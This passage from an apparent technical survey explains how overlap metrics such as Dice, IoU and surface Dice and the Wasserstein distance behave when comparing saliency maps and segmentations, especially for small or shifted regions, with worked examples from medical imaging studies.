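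Averaging can hide this effect. Another example from 2021 has four images, three with a large structure and one with a small structure. The average Dice of 0.82 looks good, but separate averages for large and small structures show a much worse result for the small one. That low score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the algorithm handles small structures badly, because the same outline error lowers Dice more when the structure is small.

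Pooling the pixels of all images before computing Dice has the opposite drawback, because a large region can hide a failure on a small one. Suppose an algorithm outlines a 2,500-pixel region perfectly in one image and completely misses a 9-pixel region in another. The average of the two Dice scores is 0.50, but the pooled Dice is 0.998. It is easy to pool pixels by accident. In 2023, Reinke and colleagues found that TorchMetrics, a popular software package, did so by default.

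Small regions can also have little effect on Dice when the same image contains a larger one. The 2023 paper shows an image with three structures, where a prediction that finds only one has a higher Dice than a prediction that finds all three. Similarly, when a saliency map has one large highlighted area and several small ones, its overall score can be stable but contain almost no information about the small areas.

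*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a companion set of recommendations, suggests treating the outlining of very small structures as a detection problem, where the main question is whether the algorithm found the object at all.

### Saliency maps and small findings on chest X-rays

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested how well seven saliency methods locate ten kinds of finding, including lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Two radiologists drew the reference regions, and three others outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. The researchers cut each saliency map at a threshold and computed its IoU with the reference region. They also computed a hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's highest-valued pixel lies inside the reference region.

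Grad-CAM with a DenseNet121 network generally did best, so most of the analysis concerns that combination. Its IoU was higher for findings that took up more of the image (regression coefficient 0.566, 95 percent confidence interval 0.526 to 0.606). Saporta and colleagues had rescaled the size variable, so the coefficient shows the direction of the effect but not the gain in IoU per unit of area. Elongated and irregular findings had lower scores. Each regression used only one of these features, so part of the effect of size could be due to shape or to the kind of disease.

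The examples with squares suggest that IoU would be lower for small findings even if the maps were equally accurate at every size. The human benchmark helps separate this effect from real errors in the maps, because the radiologists outlined the same findings and were scored with the same formula. For lung lesions, which are often small, Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2 percent lower than the radiologists', the largest gap of any finding. Random instability in the score would not consistently favour the radiologists, so the maps were worse at locating these lesions.

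It is less clear that the maps' errors were larger for small findings. Suppose that a radiologist's outline is always 2 pixels out of place and a saliency map's is always 8 pixels out of place, both sideways. For a square finding 50 pixels wide, their IoUs are 0.92 and 0.72, so the map's is 22 percent lower. For one 10 pixels wide, the IoUs are 0.67 and 0.11, so the map's is 83 percent lower. This relative gap almost quadruples even though the map is 8 pixels out of place in both cases. An 8-pixel error is still a serious failure when the finding is only 10 pixels wide.

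The hit rate doesn't depend on overlap between areas, but it was also lower for small findings. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM was 65.9 percent worse than the radiologists, with a wide confidence interval (35.3 to 91.7 percent). This doesn't show that the maps locate small findings less precisely, because small targets are harder to hit. A random point has a 20 percent chance of landing in a region that covers a fifth of the image, but a 1 percent chance of landing in one that covers a hundredth. If a map's highest pixel were always 8 pixels from the centre of the finding, it would hit the 50-pixel finding and miss the 10-pixel one. Comparing precision would require measuring the errors in pixels.

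Saliency maps may also be too coarse for small findings, which is a more direct reason to expect real failures. Saporta and colleagues inspected the maps with a radiologist and found that the highlighted areas tended to be much larger than the experts' outlines. They suspect that the coarse grid is the cause. Their Grad-CAM maps had 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarged to fit X-rays that were usually about 2,000 pixels on each side, so one cell covers about 20,000 pixels. If a map highlights an area the size of one cell, and a lesion of 50 by 50 pixels lies entirely inside it, the IoU is only 0.12. This low score is stable, because moving the highlighted area by a few pixels would not change it as long as the lesion stayed inside.

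The same limit applies whenever two areas differ greatly in size. If one area is ten times as large as the other, Dice can't be higher than about 0.18, even when the larger area contains the smaller one. *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions* warns that comparisons can be unreliable when one map has many more positive pixels than the other. Its eye-tracking maps were blank over most of the picture, while its saliency maps, made by covering patches of the picture and recording the effect on the classifier, typically had more positive pixels.

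Thin objects combine several of these problems. The network recognised "support devices" on chest X-rays, a category that includes tubes and wires, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect). Yet Grad-CAM's average IoU for these devices was 0.163, and its hit rate was 0.357, compared with above 0.9 for the radiologists. The radiologists evidently agreed on where the devices were, so an ambiguous reference region can't explain most of the gap in hit rate. The low IoU is harder to interpret because a small sideways error can remove most of the overlap with a thin tube.

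A saliency method isn't necessarily at fault when its map highlights the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues note that the network may have relied on something other than the disease, in which case a map that accurately shows what the network used would also have a low IoU. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* compared the peaks of saliency maps with expert-marked regions on chest X-rays, and the IoU varied substantially over five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks may have learned to use different parts of the image, or small changes in the maps may have changed the score a lot. One way to check is to move a map by one pixel without retraining the network and compute the score again, which shows how much the score changes because of the shift alone.

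## Can Dice be made stable for small areas?

Most attempts to fix Dice come from medical segmentation, where one of the two regions is an expert's outline and is treated as correct. Some of these fixes don't make sense in a stability test, because neither saliency map is the correct one.

### Adding a constant

Programmers often add a small constant ε to the numerator and the denominator:

$$D_\varepsilon=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|+\varepsilon}{|A|+|B|+\varepsilon}$$

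Adding a small constant ε to the numerator and denominator of Dice gives two empty areas a score of ε/ε, or 1, instead of 0/0. Tilborghs, Bertels and colleagues (2022) note in *The Dice loss in the context of missing or empty labels* that most papers don't report the constant, and that in their experience it is generally small, for example 10⁻⁷. A constant that small has almost no effect on other scores. If one area is empty and the other has a single stray pixel, the score is still practically 0.

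Larger constants distort the scores by making any two small areas look similar, wherever they are. With ε = 1, a 3 by 3 square that moves one pixel sideways scores 0.68, up from 0.67 without the constant. With ε = 100 it scores 0.95, but two 3 by 3 squares in opposite corners of the image also score 0.85. With the same constant, two squares 50 pixels wide in opposite corners score only 0.02.

In training, a constant can have a large effect. Tilborghs and colleagues deliberately set it to the average size of the structure, which was 8,789 voxels in one experiment on brain tumours, to teach a network to highlight nothing when the structure was absent. *Multiview and Multiclass Image Segmentation using Deep Learning in Fetal Echocardiography* (2021) reports the same effect happening by accident. It combined heart images from different views, so some structures were missing from some images.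 The Dice scores for some structures suddenly dropped to zero on the validation images while the training loss kept improving. For a missing structure, the score is close to 1 only if the network predicts almost nothing, so training could push the predictions for that structure to zero in every image. Both papers are about segmentation. For comparing finished saliency maps, a tiny constant is harmless but no better than stating how empty pairs are scored.

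### Fixing the size of the area

Keeping the top 5 percent of pixels in every 224 by 224 map selects about 2,509 pixels from each. No area is then empty, and every pair of maps has the same denominator and the same chance score of 0.05, which makes scores comparable across images. If the pixels form a single disc, it is about 57 pixels across, and shifting it by one pixel lowers Dice from 1 to 0.98.

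But a map may not have 2,509 important pixels. Suppose two maps agree exactly on 100 important pixels and the other 2,409 in each are noise. They share about 116 of the noise pixels by chance, so their Dice is only 0.09. Conversely, if two maps highlight entirely different sets of 100 important pixels but fill the rest with the same 2,409 pixels, perhaps along the edges in the picture, their Dice is 0.96.

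A fixed size is also little help when the highlighted pixels are scattered. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, worked on this problem with saliency maps. They keep *k* fixed, but a pixel of one area counts as shared if it is near any pixel of the other:

$$\frac{|N_w(A)\cap B|}{k}$$

Here N_w(A) contains A and all pixels up to *w* rows and *w* columns away from a pixel of A. Widening B instead of A gives a second score, which can differ from the first.

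In one example, an attack of the kind that Ghorbani and colleagues devised altered a photograph of a flower to change its Integrated Gradients map. The top 1,000 pixels before and after the attack had an overlap of 0.14. The two scores were 0.25 and 0.37 with *w* = 1, and 0.40 and 0.62 with *w* = 2. On MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (its counterpart for clothing), widening the area from the attacked image with *w* = 1 raised the average from near 0.4 to above 0.9. The researchers conclude that the attack mostly moves importance locally.

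Some of that increase may be due to chance. MNIST images have only 784 pixels, and Kamath and colleagues used *k* = 100. Two random sets of 100 pixels score 0.13 on average without a tolerance and about 0.69 with *w* = 1. On a 224 by 224 map with *k* = 1,000, the chance score is 0.02 without a tolerance, 0.16 with *w* = 1 and 0.39 with *w* = 2. Pixels in real maps tend to cluster, which changes these figures, but reporting the chance score is even more important when a tolerance is used.

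The Pointing Game, a hit rate for saliency maps, also uses a tolerance. According to *Respect the model* (2024), a map counts as a hit if its highest-valued pixel is at most 15 pixels outside the target, so that coarse maps can be compared fairly with fine ones. A target 10 pixels wide is then treated as if it were about 40 pixels wide.

### Blurring both maps

Blurring spreads each pixel's importance over its neighbours, so a small shift no longer removes all the overlap. After a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels, a single highlighted pixel becomes a round spot. For two such spots *d* pixels apart, the soft Dice coefficient with minima is

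$$D_{\min}=2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Only the ratio of *d* to σ matters. Spots one pixel apart score 0.62 with a blur of 1 pixel and 0.92 with a blur of 5.

The blur also hides real differences. Two spots 10 pixels apart have a Dice score of 0.32 with a blur of 5 pixels and 0.80 with a blur of 20, even though one might be on a small lesion and the other beside it. Grad-CAM peaks on a 7 by 7 grid move in steps of 32 pixels, and spots one step apart reach 0.92 only with a blur of 160 pixels, most of the width of the image.

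Kamath and colleagues tested a version of this on saliency maps, but with rank correlation instead of Dice. They replaced each score with the average over a small window and then compared the rankings. They also proved that this averaging never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps.

With signed maps, the order of blurring and taking absolute values matters. If neighbouring pixels score 1 and −1, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 1. Blurring a speckled Integrated Gradients map before removing the signs can therefore erase much of it.

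### Comparing outlines with a tolerance

Surface Dice, also called the normalised surface distance, ignores the interiors of the two areas and measures how much of their outlines agree to within a tolerance τ:

$$D_\tau=\frac{|S_A^{\tau}|+|S_B^{\tau}|}{|S_A|+|S_B|}$$

|S_A| is the length of A's outline, and |S_A^τ| is the length of the part that lies within τ of B's outline. The table shows what happens when a square moves sideways and the tolerance is one pixel.

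| Shift in pixels | Dice, 3 wide | Surface Dice, 3 wide | Dice, 50 wide | Surface Dice, 50 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

For shifts of one or two pixels, the size of the square now affects the score much less. But surface Dice is also unstable at the tolerance, where shifting the large square by one more pixel halves its score.

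*Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* (Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues, 2018) introduced surface Dice for planning radiotherapy. Clinicians correct a network's outlines by hand, so the researchers wanted to know how much of each outline needs redrawing. They set each organ's tolerance at the 95th percentile of the distances between different experts' outlines of it.

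Nikolov and colleagues tested their network on 24 CT scans. For the left cochlea, which is about 66 cubic millimetres, the average Dice was 0.818 and the average surface Dice was 0.986. For the brain, which is about 20,000 times larger, Dice was 0.990 and surface Dice was 0.951. The network therefore looks much worse on the cochlea than on the brain when scored by Dice, but slightly better when scored by surface Dice. The tolerance in surface Dice doesn't help when the network misses a structure completely. The network sometimes failed to find a lens of the eye, and surface Dice for the right lens was 0 in one scan. The team left it to future work to check how well surface Dice predicts the time clinicians save.

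Reinke and colleagues also found in their examples that a structure's size affects boundary measures considerably less than it affects Dice. *Metrics reloaded* recommends surface Dice as the default when a score should allow for imprecise annotation.

All of this evidence is about segmentation. Saliency maps have no equivalent of expert disagreement for setting the tolerance, so an analyst would have to base it on something else, such as the shift that rotating an image and rotating its map back can cause. Surface Dice is also a poor fit for gradient maps. If the highlighted area is hundreds of isolated pixels, it is nearly all outline, and much of that may be close to the other map's outline by chance.

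Surface Dice takes little computation, since the time grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, but it is easy to compute incorrectly. *MeshMetrics* (2025) points out that distances between boundaries take several non-trivial steps to compute, whereas overlap scores are straightforward on a pixel grid. Nikolov and colleagues warn that counting the pixels on the boundary can cause substantial errors, so their software places the boundary between pixels.

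### Correcting the score for size

*Shifts 2.0* (2022) introduced a normalised Dice coefficient (nDSC) for finding multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, because ordinary Dice tends to be higher for patients with more lesion tissue. Raina, Molchanova and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Bias in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, studied it in detail. Let *p* be the number of wrongly highlighted pixels and *n* the number of missed pixels, both divided by the number of correctly highlighted pixels. Then

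$$D=\frac{2}{2+p+n},\qquad \text{nDSC}=\frac{2}{2+\kappa p+n},\qquad \kappa=h\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)$$

where *h* is the number of pixels inside the correct region divided by the number outside it, and *r* is the average share of the image that the correct regions cover. For a region of average size, κ is 1 and nDSC equals Dice. Wrongly highlighted pixels count for less when the region is smaller than average, and for more when it is larger. The reasoning starts from a program that highlights the whole image. Its Dice is higher when the lesions are larger, although it has found nothing. The factor κ makes its score the same for every image, and Raina and colleagues expected this to reduce the bias for more sensible predictions too.

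They tested nDSC on 59 scans with two segmentation networks. For the first network, the rank correlation between the score and the amount of lesion tissue was 0.481 with Dice and 0.056 with nDSC. For the second, the correlations were 0.582 and 0.106. The first network's average Dice was 0.502 on the 30 scans with the least lesion tissue and 0.652 on the other 29. Its average nDSC was 0.584 and 0.619 on the same two groups.

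Raina and colleagues call the large gap in Dice misleading. But a correlation near zero doesn't prove that nDSC is fair. Large lesions may really be easier to outline, in which case a fair score should be higher for them.

The correction can be extreme on saliency maps. Suppose the correct regions cover 1 percent of a 224 by 224 image on average, and one of them is only 3 by 3 pixels. Its κ is 0.018, so wrongly highlighted pixels barely lower the score. A map that highlights 100 pixels, including all 9 correct ones, has a Dice of 0.17 and an nDSC of 0.92. If the 100-pixel area is the correct one and the map highlights only the 9 pixels, nDSC is 0.17. The score depends on which area counts as correct, so nDSC can't serve as a distance between two saliency maps in a stability test. *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient* (2025) reports that nDSC is not yet widely used,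 even in medical imaging.

### Pooling images or separating them by size

An analyst can also leave Dice as it is and change how the images are combined. Pooling adds up the pixels of all images before dividing:

$$D_{\text{pool}}=\frac{2\sum_i|A_i\cap B_i|}{\sum_i\bigl(|A_i|+|B_i|\bigr)}$$

Pooled Dice equals an average of the separate Dice scores, with each image weighted by |Aᵢ| + |Bᵢ|. A pair of empty areas has no weight, and a pair that is empty except for a stray pixel has very little. Noisy scores from small areas therefore hardly affect the total, but real failures on those areas hardly affect it either. Like ordinary averaging, pooling doesn't correct for shifts. With a fixed top-*k* area, all the weights are equal, so pooling gives the ordinary average.

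Pooled scores are more common in the segmentation literature, according to *RankSEG-RMA* (2025), but researchers increasingly prefer a separate score for each image because large objects dominate pooled scores. Sometimes pooling has a practical reason. Nikolov and colleagues used it for scans in which experts had outlined only a few slices.

The alternative is to report small and large regions separately. This doesn't make any single score more stable, but it keeps a difference in size from being mistaken for a difference in quality. Each group also needs a benchmark. *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient* suggests a way to get one, using organs. It adds or removes a fixed margin around each organ's outline and scores the result against the original, so the differences in score can't come from a network. For saliency maps, the effect of a one-pixel shift could serve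 as the benchmark for each size group. The drawback of separate groups is that each average is less precise, since splitting 100 images into four equal groups doubles its standard error.

Grouping by image is not enough when one image contains both large and small regions. *Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection* (2025) evaluates each object separately, so a program can't get a good score by finding only the large ones. Salient object detection means finding the objects that stand out in a picture, so the paper doesn't test explanations of classifiers either.

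### The "Wasserstein Dice" score

*Generalised Wasserstein Dice Score for Imbalanced Multi-class Segmentation using Holistic Convolutional Networks* (Fidon, Li and colleagues, 2017) combines Dice with the Wasserstein distance. The score moves probability between class labels, not between positions in the image, so it does not remedy Dice's sensitivity to small shifts.

Fidon and colleagues trained a network to label each voxel of a brain scan as background or as one of four types of tumour tissue. Ordinary Dice treats all mistakes between labels alike, so they gave each pair of labels a distance, such as 0.2 between the necrotic and the non-enhancing core of a tumour, and 1 between any tumour tissue and background. At each voxel, they used these distances to compute the Wasserstein distance between the predicted label probabilities and the correct ones, and put the results into a formula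 like that of Dice. The best version, which began training with ordinary Dice, raised the average Dice for the whole tumour from 0.83 to 0.89.

With only two labels, "highlighted" and "not highlighted", the Wasserstein distance at each pixel is the difference between two probabilities, and the score reduces to a form of soft Dice. If two maps each highlight a single pixel, the score is 0 whether those pixels are neighbours or in opposite corners.

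### Which remedy helps with which problem

| Remedy | Cause of instability it addresses | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Small constant | Two empty areas | Segmentation |
| Fixed top-*k* area | Empty areas and areas of varying size | Saliency maps |
| Top-*k* with a tolerance | Shifts of up to *w* pixels | Saliency maps |
| Blurring | Shifts that are small compared with the blur | Saliency maps, with rank correlation |
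| Surface Dice | Shifts and outline errors within the tolerance | Segmentation |
| nDSC | Lower scores for small regions | Segmentation |
| Pooling | Empty pairs and noisy scores from small areas | Segmentation |
| Separate scores by size | None, but it compares like with like | Segmentation |
| Wasserstein Dice | None, with two labels | Segmentation |

A blur or a boundary tolerance of a few pixels seems the most useful remedy for compact highlighted areas, because it directly reduces the effect of small shifts. Neither distinguishes a miss of 50 pixels from a miss of 150, unless the blur or tolerance is so wide that it also hides small errors.

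## What does the Wasserstein distance measure that overlap does not?

Suppose two saliency maps each highlight a small area, one 50 pixels from its target and the other 150. Neither area overlaps its target, so both maps have a Dice coefficient of 0. Their Wasserstein distances from the target are 50 and 150 pixels, because that is how far the importance would have to move. Leonid Kantorovich studied how to move mass with the least total work in 1942, and Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas applied the idea to image databases in 1998. The Wasserstein distance is also called the earth mover's distance, a name that Gide, Dodge and Karam (2016) explain in *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* by treating two maps as two ways of piling up the same amount of dirt.

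### From two maps to a transport plan

Dividing each of two maps with no negative scores by its sum gives every pixel a share of its map's total importance, or "mass", so each map's mass adds up to 1. $P_i$ is the mass of pixel *i* in one map, and $Q_j$ is the mass of pixel *j* in the other. The ground distance $d_{ij}$ measures how far one unit of mass must move to get from pixel *i* to pixel *j*, usually as the straight-line distance in pixels.

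A transport plan is a table of numbers $f_{ij}$, each of which says how much mass goes from pixel *i* to pixel *j*. The rows must add up to the first map and the columns to the second:

$$\sum_j f_{ij}=P_i,\qquad \sum_i f_{ij}=Q_j,\qquad f_{ij}\ge 0$$

The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest such plan:

$$W(P,Q)=\min_f\sum_{i,j}f_{ij}\,d_{ij}$$

Since the total mass is 1, W is the average distance that importance travels under the cheapest plan.

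Three pixels in a row are enough for an example. Let P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Q = (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The left pixel has 0.5 too much, the middle pixel needs 0.2 and the right pixel needs 0.3. One plan is:

| From | To left | To middle | To right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

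Multiplying each amount moved by its distance in pixels gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 for this plan. No plan can have a smaller total. The left pixel must drop from 0.6 to 0.1, so at least 0.5 must cross the border between left and middle. The left and middle pixels together must drop from 0.9 to 0.6, so at least 0.3 must cross the next border. Each crossing is a move of one pixel, so the total is at least 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

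Another plan, which moves 0.5 from left to middle and 0.3 from middle to right, gives the same Wasserstein distance. The distance is unique, but more than one plan may give it, so an analyst who wants to draw arrows showing where the importance "went" should be careful.

The amount that crosses each border is the difference between the two running totals at that point. *VeriX-Anon* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced data anonymisation, gives the general formula for distributions on a line, which adds up the absolute differences between the two cumulative distributions. This shortcut doesn't work for images, because mass can take many routes around any given pixel. Finding the plan with the least total movement for a full-size map takes a lot of computation.

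Laying the rows of an image end to end lets us use the one-dimensional formula, which is easy to compute, but the result does not measure distance in the image. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method for probability maps over a geographic grid and calls the result a "rasterized" Wasserstein distance. On a 224 by 224 saliency map, the method would put vertical neighbours 224 steps apart. It would put the last pixel of one row and the first pixel of the next only one step apart, although they are on opposite sides of the image.

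### Overlap multiplied by distance

In the plan shown in the table, half of the mass stays where it is. There is always a cheapest plan in which all the mass that two maps share stays in place. If some mass arrives at a pixel while other mass leaves it, sending the arriving mass straight to the final destination costs no more. The shared mass is the sum of the smaller of the two values at each pixel, which is the histogram intersection (SIM). The Wasserstein distance is therefore a product:

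$$W=(1-\text{SIM})\times\bar d$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance travelled by the mass that moves. In the example, 0.5 moves by an average of 1.6 pixels, which gives 0.8. Overlap scores contain only the first factor.

If every move between different pixels counts as a distance of 1, however far apart they are, then $\bar d$ is 1 and the transport distance equals 1 − SIM. For two highlighted areas of the same size, this is also the Dice distance. If each area has *n* pixels and they share *s*, each pixel holds 1/*n* of the mass, so SIM is *s*/*n*, the same as the Dice coefficient. For areas of equal size, the Dice distance is therefore a transport distance that ignores how far the mass moves.

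Dice and SIM do not match exactly when the areas differ in size. If a 100-pixel area lies inside a 1,000-pixel area, Dice is 0.18 but SIM is 0.10. Each pixel of the larger area holds a thousandth of that map's mass, so the 100 shared pixels hold a tenth of it.

The Wasserstein distance multiplies the mass that moves by how far it moves, so a one-pixel shift gives the same distance for a large square and a small one. When a highlighted square 50 pixels wide moves one pixel sideways, all but one of its columns overlap with the new square. One fiftieth of the mass has to move 50 pixels, from one side of the square to the other, so the distance is 1 pixel. For a square 3 pixels wide, a third of the mass has to move 3 pixels, and the distance is again 1 pixel. Dice falls much further for the smaller square because a larger share of it no longer overlaps.

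Shifting any saliency map by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of one pixel between the original and the shifted map, as long as the shift pushes nothing off the edge. Moving all the mass by one pixel turns one map into the other, so the distance is at most one pixel. It can't be less, because the centre of mass also moves one pixel, and the average length of the moves can't be shorter than that.

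The Wasserstein distance between two maps is never smaller than the distance between their centres of mass, which Ghorbani and colleagues used as one of their measures, but it can be much larger. If one map has a single spot and the other has two equal spots, one 50 pixels to its left and one 50 pixels to its right, the centres of mass coincide but the Wasserstein distance is 50 pixels.

An error in the outline also produces about the same Wasserstein distance whatever the size of the highlighted area. If a square is one pixel too large on every side, the distance is roughly 0.8 pixels, whether the square is 3 pixels wide or 50.

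#### Capping the ground distance

An analyst can also cap the ground distance, which gives a measure between the two extremes. With a cap of 20, moves of up to 20 pixels count at their full length and all longer moves count as 20. Gide and colleagues note that an eye-fixation benchmark by Judd and colleagues used a capped distance. The table compares a square 10 pixels wide with shifted copies of itself.

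| Shift in pixels | Dice distance | Wasserstein, capped at 20 | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 150 | 1 | 20 | 150 |

A cap limits the influence of distant pixels, but it also makes the effect of a shift depend on the size of the area again. Shifting a 50-pixel-wide square by one pixel is equivalent to moving one fiftieth of its mass by 50 pixels, which gives a distance of 1 pixel. A cap of 20 pixels reduces this to 20/50, or 0.4 pixels. With a cap of 1 pixel, the result is 1 − SIM. To measure shifts, the cap should therefore be larger than the highlighted areas.

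#### When distance should not count

An overlap measure, which ignores distance, can also be the better choice, for example when testing whether one feature reliably outranks another over repeated runs of a random explanation method. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* uses the continuous Jaccard distance for this. It proves that if each feature's scores converge to its true importance as the number of runs grows, the Jaccard distance between the score distributions of neighbouring features in the ranking approaches 1, however close their importances are. The Wasserstein distance between the same distributions would approach the difference between the two importances, which could be tiny.

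### Stray pixels and faint backgrounds

A small highlighted area causes trouble for the Wasserstein distance too, though for a different reason. Suppose one map highlights 4 pixels, and the other highlights the same 4 plus a stray pixel 100 pixels away. The stray pixel holds a fifth of the second map's mass, so it adds about 20 pixels of distance. That is as much as if the whole area had moved 20 pixels. With an area of 1,000 pixels, the same stray pixel adds only 0.1. In general, for a stray pixel at distance *L* from an area of *n* pixels,

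$$W\approx\frac{L}{n+1}$$

The stray pixel affects Dice much less, leaving it at 0.89 for the 4-pixel area. So the Wasserstein distance removes the extra sensitivity of small areas to shifts, but not their sensitivity to isolated errors. The effect of an isolated error now depends on where it is. A stray pixel 2 pixels away would add only about 0.4 to the distance.

These examples use highlighted areas, but the Wasserstein distance doesn't need a threshold, and analysts usually apply it to the full grid of scores. Faint scores then matter because there are so many of them. For example, a 224 by 224 map might have a central disc of 500 pixels that each score 1, while every other pixel scores 0.01. The background would look empty on a heat map, but its 49,676 pixels add up to 497, almost as much as the disc's 500.

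The Wasserstein distance between this map and the same map without its faint background is about 39 pixels, because half of the mass has to travel from all over the image to the disc. Thresholding both maps at half the maximum would give two identical discs and a Dice of 1. Setting faint scores to zero before computing the Wasserstein distance would be reasonable, but it would again require choosing a threshold.

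*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) describes the same tendency in predictions of human gaze, where spreading density over a larger area generally increases the earth mover's distance. In comparisons between saliency methods, a method with a diffuse background can therefore have a large distance from a known object even if its peak is in exactly the right place.

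### When a small distance is misleading

The Wasserstein distance can also be small for maps that have no highlighted pixels in common. For example, one map might highlight the black squares of a chessboard and another the white squares, with each square one pixel wide. Their Dice score is 0, but their Wasserstein distance is only 1 pixel because each unit of mass only has to move to the next pixel. A solid region that has moved one pixel gives the same distance.

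The Wasserstein distance can be small even when two maps highlight different pixels, as long as those pixels are near each other. This may suit a speckled gradient map, where the region matters more than the exact pixels, but it also means that unrelated speckle can look close. Two random sets of 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 image share only about 1 percent of their pixels, while their Wasserstein distance is roughly 10 pixels. An analyst who accepts 10 pixels as a small error for a compact peak would also accept random noise under the same threshold.

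The Wasserstein distance can favor a map that highlights a point between several targets over one that highlights a single target. If the target consists of three equal spots, each 100 pixels from the other two, a map that highlights one spot has to move two thirds of its mass 100 pixels, so its distance is 67. A map that highlights only the point in the middle has to move all its mass, but by only 58 pixels, so it gets the better score even though it highlights nothing in the target. SIM gives the first map the higher score, 0.33 against 0. Bylinskii and colleagues observed this behavior with fixation maps and say that the earth mover's distance "hedges its bets". Relying on this distance alone would be a mistake for saliency maps of images with several relevant objects.

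### Negative scores and different totals

Taking absolute values of a signed map, or setting its negative scores to zero, loses information, as the nine-pixel map showed. Another option is to split each map into a positive part and a negative part, then compare the positive parts with each other and the negative parts with each other. This keeps evidence for the class separate from evidence against it.

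Comparing the positive and negative parts separately can give noise too much weight. Suppose that a map's positive scores add up to 99 and its negative scores, which are mostly noise, add up to −1. Dividing each part by its own total makes both masses equal to 1, so a plain average of the two distances would give the negative part half the weight. Weighting each part by its share of the total importance would avoid this. The distance between the negative parts is also undefined if one map has no negative scores, much as Dice is undefined for two empty areas.

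Dividing by the total also hides differences in overall strength. Pele and Werman proposed a variant for maps with different totals, which both Gide and colleagues and Bylinskii and colleagues use:

$$\widehat W(P,Q)=\min_f\sum_{i,j}f_{ij}\,d_{ij}+\Bigl|\sum_iP_i-\sum_jQ_j\Bigr|\max_{i,j}d_{ij}$$

The plan now has to move only as much mass as the map with the smaller total contains. No pixel may send more mass than it has in the first map or receive more than it has in the second. Any leftover mass adds as much to the distance as moving it between opposite corners of the image would. If both maps add up to 1, nothing is left over and the variant equals the ordinary distance.

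The penalty for unequal totals can easily outweigh the rest of the distance. On a 224 by 224 image, the longest possible move is about 315 pixels. Suppose two maps have the same pattern, but one adds up to 10 and the other to 8. The 2 leftover units add about 630 to the distance, as much as moving all 8 units of the smaller map by 79 pixels. The penalty only makes sense if the totals are in the same units and the difference between them matters. Maps from different saliency methods usually don't meet both conditions, so the ordinary distance is safer for them.

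### Comparing saliency maps with a known answer

*XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of synthetic image benchmarks, uses the Wasserstein distance to score saliency maps against the pixels that are known to determine the class. It scales both to the same mass and turns the distance into a score:

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{W}{d_{\max}}$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any two pixels. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for testing explanation methods, uses the same score and notes that a perfect map has to cover the known pixels evenly.

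*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies this approach to the absolute values of the signed scores, using 64 by 64 images of tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, on a noisy background. The paper studies "suppressor" pixels, which carry no information about the class by themselves but help a network subtract noise from the pixels that do. A saliency method may highlight suppressor pixels because the network uses them. The paper presents PatternLocal, a method meant to leave them out, and reports that it consistently outperformed the other methods on the benchmark.

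Both *XAI-TRIS* and *EXACT* also report precision, which is the fraction of the top *k* pixels that belong to the known set, where *k* is the size of that set. Because the two sets are the same size, this equals their Dice coefficient. Precision treats all misplaced pixels alike, whereas the Wasserstein score penalizes a remote suppressor pixel more than one right beside the shape. The remote pixel isn't obviously the worse mistake, because both pixels are in the background and neither carries information about the class.

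Dividing by the largest possible distance also gives poor maps decent scores. On a 64 by 64 image, that distance is 89 pixels. A map with the same value at every pixel contains no information, but it would still score about 0.7 against a small target in the centre and about 0.45 against one in a corner. Readers need a baseline like this to interpret the scores.

#### A test with shapes and LIME

The need for a baseline also comes up in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023). They drew 128 by 128 pixel images of a few simple shapes and computed each image's label from the shapes with a known formula. In one version, the label was a weighted sum of the numbers of circles, squares and crosses, with weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. These weights give the importance of each shape, so they can be used to make a correct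 saliency map for every image.

The researchers checked these correct maps against LIME, an existing method that hides parts of the image and records the effect. Each image had few enough shapes that LIME could try every combination of hidden shapes instead of a random sample. For neural networks trained on the labels, the average distance between LIME's maps and the correct maps was between 0.068 and 0.086, where 1 is the worst value. When LIME used the formula itself instead of a network and tried as few combinations as possible, the distances were between 0.29 and 0.87.

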